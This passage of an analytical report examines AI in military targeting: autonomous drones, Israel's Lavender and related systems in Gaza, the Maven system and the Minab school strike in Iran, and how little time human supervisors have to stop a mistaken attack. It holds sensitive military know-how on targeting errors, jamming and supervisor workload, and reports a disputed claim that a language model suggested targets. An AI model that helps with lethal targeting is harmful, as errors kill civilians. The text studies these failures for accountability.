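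A pilot with live video and a working link might have prevented the deaths by seeing the apartment building and steering around it, but that would have depended on flying skill rather than on identifying the target. Pilots also crash drones, and one who kept this drone on course would have hit the propane tanks, perhaps killing more people. The case is therefore better evidence that it is dangerous to send a drone over a city with no way to abort than evidence of whether human review works.

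According to Tom's Hardware, Zaporizhzhia now has about 240 miles of anti-drone netting, and people there have propped plastic sheets at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse the drones' image recognition. This may protect the tanks, but no one has publicly explained what the drone does if it reaches its destination and does not detect its intended target. If it then attacks another type of object, the sheets may only shift the danger to something nearby.

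### Why a mistaken identification is hard to prove

None of the accounts of these four weapons documents a verified case in which an autonomous weapon mistook a civilian for a fighter, in urban fighting or elsewhere. This is only weak evidence that such mistakes are rare, because armed forces have apparently seldom used these weapons against people, and investigators might not recognise a mistake. They would have to establish that the weapon was choosing its own targets at the time, that its software had marked the victim as a target, and that the victim was a civilian.

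Outside observers often cannot determine whether a weapon was operating autonomously. Kallenborn told The Verge that a Kargu-2 looks the same whether it is flying autonomously or under manual control. The army that launched it knows which mode it used, but may classify the information or have reasons to deny it, as Ukraine would if its own rules forbade the attack. In a firefight, it can also be hard to tell which weapon caused the harm, a problem McDonald raised about Libya, because artillery, rifles and several types of drone may all have been firing into the same street.

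Even if investigators know that the weapon was autonomous, they still need to know what its software detected. The warhead usually destroys the computer, a drone with no data link sends back no video, and according to Small Wars Journal, there may be no operator log either. In Zaporizhzhia, investigators were lucky that some drones failed to explode and that the Russians had not encrypted the computers, as they could in future drones. As far as the summaries of the investigation show, the investigators recovered a list of the objects the software looked for but no record of its last decision.

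Investigators may also have no "fighter" label to recover. STM advertised the Kargu-2 as effective against targets such as a "vehicle" or "person", and International Business Times gives "person" and "military truck" as typical categories for this kind of software. If the order was to attack everyone in an area, as reportedly happened near Bakhmut, investigators looking for a wrong label would find no error in the code.

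The victim's status as a civilian or a fighter can be just as hard to establish. In the Bakhmut test, the only reported check was another drone's flight over the area. If the victim was someone like the armed shopkeeper, an investigator would have to ask people who knew him. They may have fled, and the army that holds the street may not let the investigator in.

Mistakes with other military technology have left better evidence than those made by a drone that flies alone and blows itself up, because the drone has no crew to question. American Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, and the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. In both cases the equipment and crews survived, and investigators could question the people involved. People who have used software that proposes targets, such as Israel's Lavender, can also describe it to journalists.

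If experts can run the software from a drone recovered intact, they could test it on aerial pictures of people whose status they already know and count how many civilians it would attack. This would give the false alarm rate for those pictures, though it would not prove what happened in any particular strike.

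## Target lists made by software in Gaza and Iran

Israel has reportedly used three programs, called Lavender, Where's Daddy and the Gospel, to choose and locate targets in Gaza. The United States used another, the Maven Smart System, in its 2026 war with Iran. All four are decision-support systems, not autonomous weapons, because they propose or locate targets and people decide whether to attack. The two governments have published almost none of the systems' records, and most users who talked to journalists did so anonymously.

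### Scoring a person from data

+972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’*, published in April 2024, draws on interviews by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham with six intelligence officers who had served in the war. He identifies them only by an initial. They described software that uses files about people and needs no camera. According to Fortune (2024), which summarised the investigation but could not verify it, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant.

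To build such a system, engineers start with people they already believe to be members of an armed group. They collect data on whom these people contact, which chat groups they belong to and how often they change phones or addresses. The software then searches the rest of the population for people with similar data.

An example with invented rates shows how this can go wrong. Suppose 1.5% of a population belong to the group, and 60% of members but only 3% of other people share a chat group with a known member. Among 10,000 people, 90 members and about 296 others would share such a chat group, so a person who does has a 23% chance of being a member. Suppose also that half of members change phones every few months, compared with a tenth of everyone else. If the two signs are independent, a person who shows both has a 60% chance of being a member.

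Then war breaks out, and families flee, lose their phones and borrow new ones. If half the civilians now change phones as well, the second sign no longer helps tell fighters from civilians. The true chance falls back to 23%, but the software still calculates 60%. This is distribution shift, the same problem that made Maven's image recognition fail in snow.

Abraham's sources said Lavender wrongly marked police officers, civil defence workers and relatives of militants, whose communications resembled those of militants. If the data on them were correct and current, these were errors of wrong status. It also marked people who shared a militant's name and nickname, or who used a phone that had once belonged to a militant. These were errors of wrong data.

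The training examples can also be wrong. One source told Abraham that engineers had used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and had included civil defence workers in Lavender's training data. Software that learned accurately from those examples would have marked other rescue workers as operatives too.

An analyst could spend a day reviewing a file because the record remains available, whereas a person may be in a camera's view for only a few seconds. If the review of a file is short, it is because the organisation limited the time for it.

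### The 10% error rate and the 20-second check

About two weeks into the war, according to Abraham's sources, the army gave officers sweeping approval to use Lavender's lists. Intelligence staff had first checked a random sample of several hundred people the software had marked, and found that about 90% were affiliated with Hamas. At its peak, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people.

Because the staff drew the sample from people already marked, the 90% is an estimate of precision, the share of marked people who were marked correctly. At that precision, a list of 37,000 would contain about 3,700 wrong names, a false alarm rate of only about 0.16% among Gaza's roughly 2.3 million inhabitants. Nobody has published the number of wrongly listed people whom the army attacked.

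Chance in the sampling matters little. With 300 people in the sample, the margin of error would be about three and a half percentage points either way, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 wrong names. There are more serious reasons to doubt the figure:

- The checkers presumably relied on intelligence files. If Lavender used the same files, the two would have shared any errors in them.
- The staff checked affiliation with Hamas, which also ran Gaza's civil administration. A clerk in a ministry may be affiliated and still be a civilian.
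- The figure applies only to the threshold in use when they took the sample.

The army reportedly changed the threshold for counting someone as a Hamas operative. One officer told Abraham that the number of targets depended on this threshold, and that when it was lowered the machine began to list civil defence workers and police officers. As a hypothetical example, if the first 20,000 names were 90% correct and a lower threshold added 17,000 names that were 70% correct, the whole list would be 81% correct and contain about 7,100 wrong names, but staff might still quote 90%.

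The officers said the army did not require anyone to examine the raw intelligence on low-ranking suspects or find out why the machine had selected them. The officers typically spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the target was male. The armed groups had no women in their military wings, so a woman on the list meant that the machine or the record was wrong.

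Checking whether a target is male catches some errors quickly, but it can't show that the civil defence worker, the militant's brother or the man with the second-hand phone was wrongly listed. If a quarter of the 3,700 wrong names had belonged to women (an invented share), checking every name would have removed 925 of them and raised precision from 90% to about 92%. Spending three minutes on the same question would not have removed any more. The reviewers needed to ask other questions, such as whether the man was a fighter and whether the phone was still his.

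### From a file to a family home

According to Common Dreams, the Gospel, also known by its Hebrew name Habsora, marks buildings and structures, while Lavender marks people. Where's Daddy, the phone-tracking program from the first section, links these two kinds of target. The Conversation reports that it alerted the military when people Lavender had identified returned home, often to their families.

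An error in a file could therefore lead to a strike through the following steps. Lavender gives a man a high score, and an officer approves his name. Staff attach a phone number to the name. Where's Daddy tracks the phone and sends an alert when it arrives at the family's address. An officer estimates how many civilians are in the building and chooses a bomb. An aircraft drops it some time later, perhaps hours.

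Each step relies on the one before. Suppose the man named really is a member in 90% of cases, still has the phone in 90%, and is still at home when the bomb lands in 80%. If these errors are independent, only about 65% of strikes hit an intended target who really is a member. The last two rates are invented, but officers reported both kinds of failure. One told Abraham that Palestinians changed phones all the time during the war and might give one to a friend or a wife. Another recalled attacks that killed a family for nothing because the target was not at home.

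Even if every step is right, the attack hits people in their homes at night, and the relatives of a correctly identified fighter are bystanders. International Business Times UK's *Israeli AI Technology Used to Identify 37,000 Hamas Targets* quotes an intelligence officer from the investigation as saying that the army bombed suspects at home "without hesitation, as a first option". According to Abraham's sources, the army was willing to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for one junior militant during the first weeks. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that an order of 7 October 2023 had let mid-ranking officers risk the lives of up to 20 civilians in a strike. The deaths in these homes are therefore little guide to how often the software was wrong.

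### The pressure for more targets

Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said before the war that the army used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that a new machine had produced 100 in a day. That is about 730 times the earlier rate. Unless the number of reviewers grows by a similar factor, they either spend far less time on each target or leave most of the machine's targets unused.

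At 20 seconds a name, one officer could review the 37,000 names on Lavender's list in about 206 hours. At an hour a name, 20 officers working eight hours a day would need 231 days. An army that wants to use the whole list in the first weeks of a war has in practice ruled out spending an hour on each name.

Abraham's sources described such pressure from above. One said that staff quickly ran out of targets, and that superiors shouted at them and constantly demanded more. Another, a senior officer, said he checked dozens of names a day and added nothing as a human except a stamp of approval. No formal quota for reviewers is public, but having to clear dozens of names in a shift limits the time an officer can spend on each.

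*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, finds that the military has used these tools more for speed than for accuracy. It adds that outsiders cannot fully judge the reported claims unless the army opens its systems to inspection.

### The Israeli denial and the dispute over 20 seconds

The Israeli military rejected the account in a statement that The Guardian published as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). The military denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether a person is one. It said Lavender is simply a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people the army may attack. It also said analysts must examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definitions.

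The military's statement is the only official account, and the military has the logs. But the statement mostly describes directives, so it could be accurate even if officers under pressure did not check each target as the rules required. The military and the officers directly contradict each other on whether the software scores people.

Later reporting supports the officers on that point. In December 2024 The Washington Post described Lavender as a program that predicts how likely a Palestinian is to belong to a militant group. People familiar with the practice said the army had required two pieces of intelligence from human sources to confirm a prediction, but cut this to one when the war began. One soldier said that some troops attacked without any confirmation. This account also relies largely on unnamed sources. It describes a more substantial check than Abraham's does, since even one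 independent report on a man may reveal more than his sex. The practice may have differed between units or changed from month to month.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) argue that reviews probably did not last only seconds. They attribute what happened to the confidence levels that commanders were willing to accept. Their claim about review times is a judgement of likelihood because no log of those times is public. The 20-second figure rests on the memory of a few officers, who may have described the worst weeks or only the last step of a longer process.

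Abraham's own account supports the second half of the objection, which is the stronger half. The army reportedly measured an error rate of about 10% and then approved the system. A commander who accepts 90% confidence accepts that one name in ten will be wrong, even if every officer follows the procedure perfectly. But that does not show that the reviews were longer. A commander satisfied with 90% has little reason to have officers spend an hour on each name, so a high tolerance for error may well have led to short reviews.

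Giving the officers more time could help if they were too hurried, but if commanders had accepted the error rate, it would change little until somebody demanded greater certainty. The evidence that commanders accepted errors is better than the evidence for exactly how many seconds each review took, because several separate accounts describe relaxed rules.

### Maven and the speed of the Iran campaign

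The Maven Smart System grew out of the Pentagon's programme for recognising objects in drone video. Palantir, an American software company, builds the system, which now combines more than 150 data inputs, according to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*. That article summarises a Bloomberg investigation that drew on more than two dozen current and former American officials. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that senior American officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and to help choose the weapons.

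Officials told Bloomberg that Maven had reduced the time for some work from hours to minutes. The United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, which began on 28 February 2026. That averages about one every 86 seconds, though reviewers may have had longer for each target, because several teams can work at once and analysts build such lists long before a war. But officials said that the order for an overwhelming opening assault had shortened the time for checking and approving the targets.

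Reports disagree about a chatbot's role. According to The Decoder, Claude, a language model from the American company Anthropic, was embedded in Maven and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reports that a chatbot apparently had no decisive role in the targeting of the school in Minab, and that the available analyses point to outdated data.

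### The school in Minab

On 28 February, American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. The provincial governor put the time at about 10:45 a.m., roughly an hour after the bombing of the country began, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

Early reports put the number of deaths between about 160 and 175. The most careful public count, from the September report of the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran, is 157, including 123 children, fifteen of whom were six years old (Shalev, 2026, *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*). Minab's prosecutor counted 156, including 120 schoolchildren, 26 teachers and seven parents. The counts are close enough to leave little doubt about the scale.

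There is also little doubt that the United States fired the missile. Shalev notes that only the United States fires Tomahawks in this war. In May Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, conceded that the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. More than 120 days after the attack, the US government had not directly accepted blame, according to the Associated Press (2026). However, an official said the military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been struck.

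The error came from wrong data, like the old file on the dentist's rooms in the first section. The school stood on land that had once been part of a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces, and the main American targeting database still listed the site as an IRGC facility. By about 2017, walls and separate entrances divided the school from the compound, according to Bloomberg. Images from the following year showed brightly painted buildings and a football field. In 2019, an American analyst recorded changes at the site, but in a system that was not connected to the main database.

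Anyone who looked could have found newer information. Amnesty International (2026) published a satellite image from December 2025 that shows people in front of the walled-off school and fresh paint on its grounds and walls. Air Force Times reports that the school had a website and was active on social media. But the school stood less than 100 yards from the naval installation, where Amnesty's image shows new gates and probable guard posts. Having an apparently active military site next door may have made the old label seem believable.

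The New York Times found that targeting officials had used imagery about seven years old that did not show the school, according to The Free Press Journal. But a picture from 2019 should have shown the walls and the football field, so either the picture was older or the school was visible and nobody recognised it. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* supports the second possibility. Its sources, former military officials and people familiar with the campaign, said that officials had failed to recognise subtle changes in satellite images and that analysts had missed public information about the school or failed to enter it in the database.

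The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, writes that the mission concluded that the United States had targeted the school building intentionally, and rejected the idea that the missiles had hit it by accident during an attack on the compound next door. That does not mean that the people who aimed at the building knew it was a school. The mission also found that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, as Article 57 requires, and that this "went beyond negligence".

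### What is known about the role of AI in Minab

According to Bloomberg's sources, Maven processed the site along with many others and recommended it as a target for the first day. If that is right, the software helped turn an old database error into a strike. The IRGC label had been in the database for years, and nobody has shown that AI made the error. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes that the reporting does not establish that a system decided on its own to attack a school. Admiral Cooper has said that people kept final authority over what to attack and when.

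Officials familiar with the Pentagon's inquiry told Bloomberg that some staff at Central Command had relied too much on Maven and had expected it to detect outdated or contradictory intelligence. This would be automation bias. Palantir answered that it was "not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, Palantir reportedly added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies, which suggests that Maven had not done this reliably, if at all, before.

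Semafor's sources thought AI would be unlikely to make this error. That is plausible, since software can compare old and new images of thousands of sites without tiring. But it would have needed a recent image and an instruction to check for changes, and no one has published a test of the new function, or any similar program, on cases like this one.

The allegation of overreliance is credible, but it is unproven because it comes from unnamed officials describing an unpublished inquiry. In October 2026 The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that officials planned to withhold the findings until after the November elections at the earliest, although the inquiry had been nearly complete for months. The Pentagon said the inquiry was still under way. The investigators examined computer logs that could show when people opened the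 file on the school, what Maven displayed to them and how long they looked.

### Too little time, or too few facts

Many people had a chance to find the mistake at Minab. The American process for approving a target traditionally involves intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers, commanders and weapons crews. The investigators found that the staff were highly confident that the site belonged to the IRGC. If all five groups relied on the same database for this, their mistakes were almost perfectly correlated, and five reviews would have caught hardly more errors than one.

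The reviewers needed information from outside the database entry, so spending twice as long on the entry alone would not have helped. A fresh satellite image or a web search might have taken only a few minutes, and the military had almost seven years to connect the analyst's 2019 note to the entry. Haste may still have mattered, because people in a hurry are less likely to look beyond the record in front of them. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, told Bloomberg that a rush is harder to justify for planned targets than in an emergency, especially when a country has chosen when to start the operation.

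The Pentagon had also removed people whose job was to look for civilians. Officials said that Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the teams working on civilian harm by about 90%, and that Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. No such specialist reviewed the school, and the rules did not require one to. At ten minutes a target, reviewing 1,000 targets would take one person about 167 hours, or ten people about 17 hours each.

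The failures described in Gaza are more varied. The first three rows of the table show kinds of error that Abraham's sources reported, and the last row shows the Minab case.

| Mistake | What would have revealed it | Where to find it | Would more time with the file have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A civil defence worker has a high score | His job | Perhaps in the raw intelligence behind the score | Yes, if the file included his job and the reviewer had to read it |
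| A man uses a militant's old phone | Who has the phone now | Recent calls, or someone who knows him | Only if the file was up to date |
| The target has left the house | Whether he is still inside | A new check just before the strike | No |
| A school is listed as a military site | What the site is used for today | The 2019 note, newer images, the school's website | No, unless the reviewer looked elsewhere |

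If the 20-second account is accurate, the first row is the clearest example of a review that was too short. The evidence may have been available, and the army told its officers they did not have to read it. In the third row, an officer could study the file for an afternoon and correctly conclude that the man was a fighter, but by the time the bomb fell, the man might be gone and his children asleep in the house.

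## How much time a supervisor has to stop an attack

The supervisor of a weapon already in flight can stop a mistaken attack only during the intervention window, the time between when he could first see an error and the last moment a stop command would work. The window matters most with a human on the loop, because the weapon attacks unless he stops it. With a human in the loop, the weapon needs his approval to attack, so if he runs out of time he only loses the target.

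### Five steps in five seconds

A drone flying at 20 metres per second reaches a target 100 metres away in 5 seconds. In that time the supervisor has to notice that something is wrong, understand what it is, decide to stop the attack and send the command, and the drone has to abort.

The time for the last step depends on how sharply the drone can turn. If it accelerates sideways at 10 metres per second squared, about the acceleration of a falling object, it moves ½ × 10 × t² metres off its path in t seconds, so it needs about 1.4 seconds to miss by 10 metres. The other times in the table are illustrative.

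| Step | Time taken | Time left before impact |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing that something is wrong | 1.0 s | 4.0 s |
| Understanding what it is | 1.5 s | 2.5 s |
| Deciding to stop the attack | 0.5 s | 2.0 s |
| Pressing the button (0.3 s) and transmitting the command (0.2 s) | 0.5 s | 1.5 s |
| Turning away | 1.4 s | 0.1 s |

Transmission and turning take 1.6 seconds, which leaves the supervisor 3.4 seconds to intervene. He needs 3.3 seconds, so he stops the attack with 0.1 seconds to spare.

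The time a supervisor needs also varies from one attempt to the next. If his times follow a bell curve with an average of 3.3 seconds and a standard deviation of one second, he will be too late in about 46% of cases. If he were one second faster on average, he would still be too late in about 14%.

Designers could give the supervisor more time by having the command switch off the warhead instead of turning the drone. If that took a tenth of a second, the supervisor would have 4.7 seconds, although the drone would still hit the man at 72 kilometres an hour.

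All this assumes that the supervisor can see the error when the drone is 100 metres away. That may be true if a child runs up to the target, but not if a plumber is carrying a pipe wrench. At 100 metres the wrench is a line about one pixel thick in the 4K image described earlier. At 30 metres the supervisor might recognise it, but by then it is too late, because the drone is 1.5 seconds from impact and needs 1.6 seconds to receive the command and turn. In the case of the armed shopkeeper, even much more time would not help.

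### A second drone

If a second drone comes within 100 metres of another civilian at the same moment, the supervisor spends 3.3 seconds on the first drone and has only 0.1 seconds left for the second, which hits its target. To save both civilians one after the other, the supervisor would need 6.6 seconds, plus 1.6 for transmission and turning, so the second drone would have to start 164 metres away. Each additional drone adds 3.3 seconds, or 66 metres, so the last of five would have to start 362 metres away.

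More likely, only one of the two drones is making a mistake, but the supervisor does not know which. If he first checks the one whose target is correct, he may need three seconds to look at the picture and decide to let it continue, and by then it is too late to stop the other. With nothing to guide his choice, he does this half the time, which halves his chance of preventing the error.

Software could help by putting the attack with the lowest confidence score at the top of the screen. That would help a supervisor catch mistakes with low scores, but not one like the Air Force program's, which had a confidence score of about 90%.

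### What jamming does to the window

The supervisor needs one radio link to receive video and another to send commands, and an enemy can jam either by flooding its receiver with noise. Jamming the video link freezes or breaks up the picture, so the supervisor can't see what is happening. If only the command link is jammed, the supervisor may see the whole approach clearly, but the drone never receives the order to stop. Buildings can also block the signal when a drone dives into a street and drops behind the roofs.

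The supervisor can stop the attack only while the link to the drone works. If the link fails when the drone is 50 metres from the target, he must have pressed the button within 2.3 seconds, a second less than he needs. Partial jamming can also make the stop command arrive too late. If jamming blocks half of all messages at random and the controller resends the command every tenth of a second, one command in four will arrive at least 0.2 seconds late, and the supervisor had only 0.1 seconds to spare.

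The drone's next action depends on a setting chosen before launch. If it breaks off the attack whenever it loses the link, the civilian is safer, but an enemy with a jammer can defeat every attack. If it continues, jamming turns a weapon with a human on the loop into one with nobody in control, much like the drones described earlier that fly without a radio link. An army that faces heavy jamming has a strong reason to let its drones continue. Requiring approval protects the civilian only if the link fails before the supervisor approves the attack. If he approves the target and then sees his mistake, he has the same problem as a supervisor on the loop.

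### How many weapons one person can supervise

Engineers call the number of vehicles that one operator can handle the *fan-out*. A simple estimate is

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

where neglect time is how long a vehicle can safely go without attention and interaction time is how long the operator spends on it when it needs help. If a drone can fly alone for 60 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of attention, one person can handle five.

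This estimate leaves out the time drones spend waiting for the operator. Slides from an MIT course distinguish between the time an operator needs to understand and solve a problem, the time a drone waits while the operator deals with other drones, and the time the operator takes to respond to a new situation. If these delays add 20 seconds to the original 15 seconds, the fan-out falls from 5 to 60/35 + 1, or about 2.7.

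In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, Cummings and Mitchell (2008) simulated identical, independent drones to estimate how waiting times affect the number one operator can control. Including the waiting times cut the predicted capacity by up to 67%, mainly because operators lost track of the situation. Under "management by exception", which is essentially a human on the loop, the software acts unless the operator objects. This should reduce waiting because the operator has less to do, but capacity still fell by 36%. So even an arrangement that makes the most of one person's attention is limited by how quickly that person can work out what is going on.

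The experiment closest to supervising many weapons at once used simulated Tomahawk cruise missiles. Each of 42 US Navy personnel monitored 8, 12 or 16 missiles in flight on two screens and redirected them to urgent new targets, while also doing other tasks of varying difficulty. With 16 missiles, participants did significantly worse on three objective measures and had a poorer grasp of the situation. The researchers compared this with air traffic control, where performance also declines when a controller handles 17 aircraft instead of 10 or 11. They suggested that performance drops sharply once an operator is busy more than 70% of the time.

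These results do not show that one operator can safely supervise twelve drones over a street. The missiles were already highly autonomous, and the participants' job was to reassign them, not to judge whether a person was a civilian. The 70% threshold is also too high for emergencies. If an operator is busy 70% of the time and an error appears at a random moment, there is a 70% chance that the operator is busy with something else. An operator can perhaps take half a minute to respond when a missile needs a new target, but in the drone example even a half-second delay would be too long.

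Other studies show how much the number of drones one person can supervise depends on the task. In *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, one experienced operator could efficiently supervise up to 15 drones, but he monitored only their technical condition. In *A Cyber-Physical-Human System for One-to-Many UAS Operations*, participants also analysed sensor data and planned flights. They managed fairly well with three drones but found it harder to handle more than six. The study attributes much of the difficulty to interactions between drones and describes the growth in complexity as exponential. The number of possible pairs of drones grows more slowly than exponentially, but still rises from 3 with three drones to 15 with six.

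The participants coped partly by grouping drones into teams and giving orders to each team. This works well for dividing up an area to search, but it would not help someone who has to check targets, because each drone may have picked out a different person.

### Takeover times in automated cars

Experiments on automated driving offer a rough check on the five-second example. In a typical simulator study, the car drives itself until an alarm sounds and the driver has to take over. Drivers usually respond to an urgent alarm within about two to three seconds, although averages differ widely between experiments. When there is no emergency, some drivers take ten seconds or more.

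The comparison probably makes the supervisor's task look easier than it is. The car sounds an alarm, but a drone that has mislabelled a civilian gives no warning because its software has classified the civilian as a normal target. A driver can also brake for an obstacle without knowing what it is, while the supervisor has to work out whether a man is a fighter. Even a driver who has put their hands on the wheel may not yet understand the traffic.

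In other respects the supervisor has an easier task than the drivers in these studies. He may already be watching the screen, whereas many of the drivers are reading or playing a game when the alarm sounds, and pressing a stop button is simpler than steering around a stalled lorry. The driving results therefore support, at best, the times for noticing and for pressing the button, and can't be used to check the 1.5 seconds for understanding, which is the step most likely to take longer in a street.

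### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, an American Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado jet descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both men on board. The battery's crew had been watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry. The computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters, and the symbol on the screen showed it coming straight at the battery.

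The crew had about one minute to decide, 12 times as long as the drone's supervisor had. The system sent an electronic identification request, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, but the Tornado did not reply. The crew launched the missile in self-defence, as their rules allowed. The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show.

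They had few other ways to check. The battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so they could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and had limited information about the surrounding airspace. No one had loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted identification mode that all coalition aircraft used. The inquiry thought the missing codes made the accident more likely, though a power failure might have disabled that mode too.

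The crew could also have waited. The inquiry found that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and had not focused on teaching them to recognise false alarms. The computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were so broad that a jet coming in to land could fit them, because they covered missiles from around the world and not just those that Iraq was likely to have.

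The training made some sense because waiting would have been dangerous if the missile had been real. But it was designed for far heavier missile attacks than Iraq launched.

The American investigation gave a narrower explanation. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a US military news story, reports that officials said the failed identification equipment had led the Patriot system to misidentify the jet. The British inquiry agreed that the equipment had failed and that the crew had followed their rules, but it also listed the rules, the training and the computer's criteria as contributing factors. The British explanation is more convincing, since armed forces have to expect such equipment to fail. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, wrote that the encrypted identification mode "performed very poorly" in the war and in many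 earlier exercises.

The Defense Science Board also examined the loss of the American F/A-18, whose pilot died after a Patriot system classified his aircraft as a ballistic missile. The board's public summary does not give the time the Patriot crew had to decide. It describes the system's operating protocol as "largely automatic".

The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control, along with new software, displays and training. More control alone would not have saved the Tornado, because the operators who shot it down had themselves decided to fire. They needed either another source of information or a good reason to doubt the symbol on the screen.

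### The USS Vincennes in 1988

The Patriot crew believed a computer that was wrong. Fifteen years earlier, the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes had misreported correct data from their computer.

On 3 July 1988 the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian fighters also used. Seven minutes later two of the ship's missiles hit the airliner, killing everyone on board, roughly 290 people.

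The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) compared the crew's testimony with tapes from Aegis, the ship's combat system. The tapes differed from the crew's reports on several important points.

| | What Aegis recorded | What the crew reported |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | A steady climb, to 13,500 feet when the missiles hit | A rapid descent |
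| Identification signal | The code that the airport tower had assigned to the flight | A military code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters |
| Route | Inside a civilian air corridor 20 miles wide | A turn away from the route into an attack position |

The identification error began when an operator picked up a military code shortly after take-off and announced that the aircraft was an F-14. The code never appeared again. He had set his equipment to the area around Bandar Abbas and had to adjust it by hand to follow a moving aircraft, so the signal may have come from a military aircraft on the ground. One officer suggested that the aircraft might be a commercial flight, but the others in the ship's control room accepted the F-14 label.

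The altitude error is harder to explain. One crew member repeatedly reported, eventually shouting, that the aircraft was descending and speeding up, although his own console would have shown it climbing. The officer who advised the captain on air threats had the figures on a console in front of him but did not look at them. He told investigators that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" whom he knew to be reliable.

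The captain, Will Rogers, was following the battle on a large screen that could not show altitude in real time. He was also dealing with the gunboats and a jammed gun while the ship, moving at 30 knots, turned so sharply that it heeled over.

Medical experts who advised the investigators suggested that "scenario fulfilment" could explain the confusion. In this state, a person under stress who is sure of what is happening rejects data that do not fit. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* gives another reason. The system had changed the airliner's track number and given the old one, 4474, to a US Navy jet. When Rogers asked about 4474, the crew correctly answered that it was descending, but they were describing the jet. *The Vincennes incident*, a Naval Postgraduate School paper, also examines whether swapped numbers contributed to the shootdown.

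Both explanations may be partly right. A swapped number could have started the false report, and the crew's expectations could have kept it going even though their consoles showed the correct altitude. The swap had much the same effect as the tracking error in the crowded market described earlier.

Rogers learned of a possible threat only about four minutes before he decided to fire, and General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, estimated that Rogers really had less than a minute to decide. But Crist noted that a quick look at the console would have shown that the aircraft was climbing. The crew had time for this check, which takes a second or two and would have corrected the report, but nobody made it.

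It is less clear that a correct altitude would have changed the captain's mind. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff thought it unlikely, because an aircraft at that height could still have attacked and only 20 to 30 seconds passed between the first report of a descent and the decision. Crist thought the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Both defended the captain's decision, but they were reviewing the conduct of their own forces.

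According to the Naval History and Heritage Command, the commander of the USS Sides, which was about 18 miles away, correctly concluded that the same aircraft was an airliner. He saw that it was climbing steadily and giving off none of the signals typical of an F-14. But he assumed that the Vincennes had better information and did not pass on his assessment. Rogers had held fire when the aircraft came within 20 miles, his original limit, because it was not transmitting like a fighter. People can therefore make sound judgements within minutes in a tense situation, but the commander of the Sides was not in the middle of a gun battle.

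### How far air defence is a guide to a street

Reviewing targets in a street should be harder than reviewing aircraft. An air defence crew can check an airliner's transponder, flight corridor and timetable, and can try to reach it by radio, although Flight 655 was 27 minutes late and did not answer the repeated warnings that the Vincennes broadcast on military and civilian emergency frequencies. A supervisor can't make any of these checks on a man walking to a bakery, who may be in view for less time than the Patriot crew had to decide.

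But both crews thought they might die if they waited. The supervisor of an attack drone is usually far from the target and can let the target go, unless the drone is protecting a patrol already under fire. The supervisor also has a camera image, while the Patriot crew had a symbol on a radar screen. A person watching a good video feed may instantly recognise a child beside the target, whom a radar operator could not see even with practice.

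The two cases also cannot show how often supervisors fail, because investigators study shootdowns and rarely report on crews that correctly hold fire. For example, the Department of Defense mentions only in passing that another American ship, the USS Halsey, warned away an apparently threatening Iranian F-14 the day before the Vincennes fired.

### A correct decision that did not reach the police

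Even a supervisor who spots the mistake in time must still tell everyone who might act on the original alert. In an example from outside war, the gun-detection software Omnilert, which analyses images from school cameras in Baltimore County, Maryland, flagged a student named Taki Allen outside Kenwood High School on 20 October 2025. He had been eating crisps after football practice. He told a local television station, in remarks quoted by CNN, that he had been holding the packet with "two hands and one finger out".

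Early accounts said that the software had mistaken the packet for a gun. A later report by the state's inspector general for education found that the movement of his hand had triggered the alert, according to The Baltimore Banner. Either way, human reviewers recognised the mistake almost at once. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives this timeline:

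| Time | Event |
|---|---|
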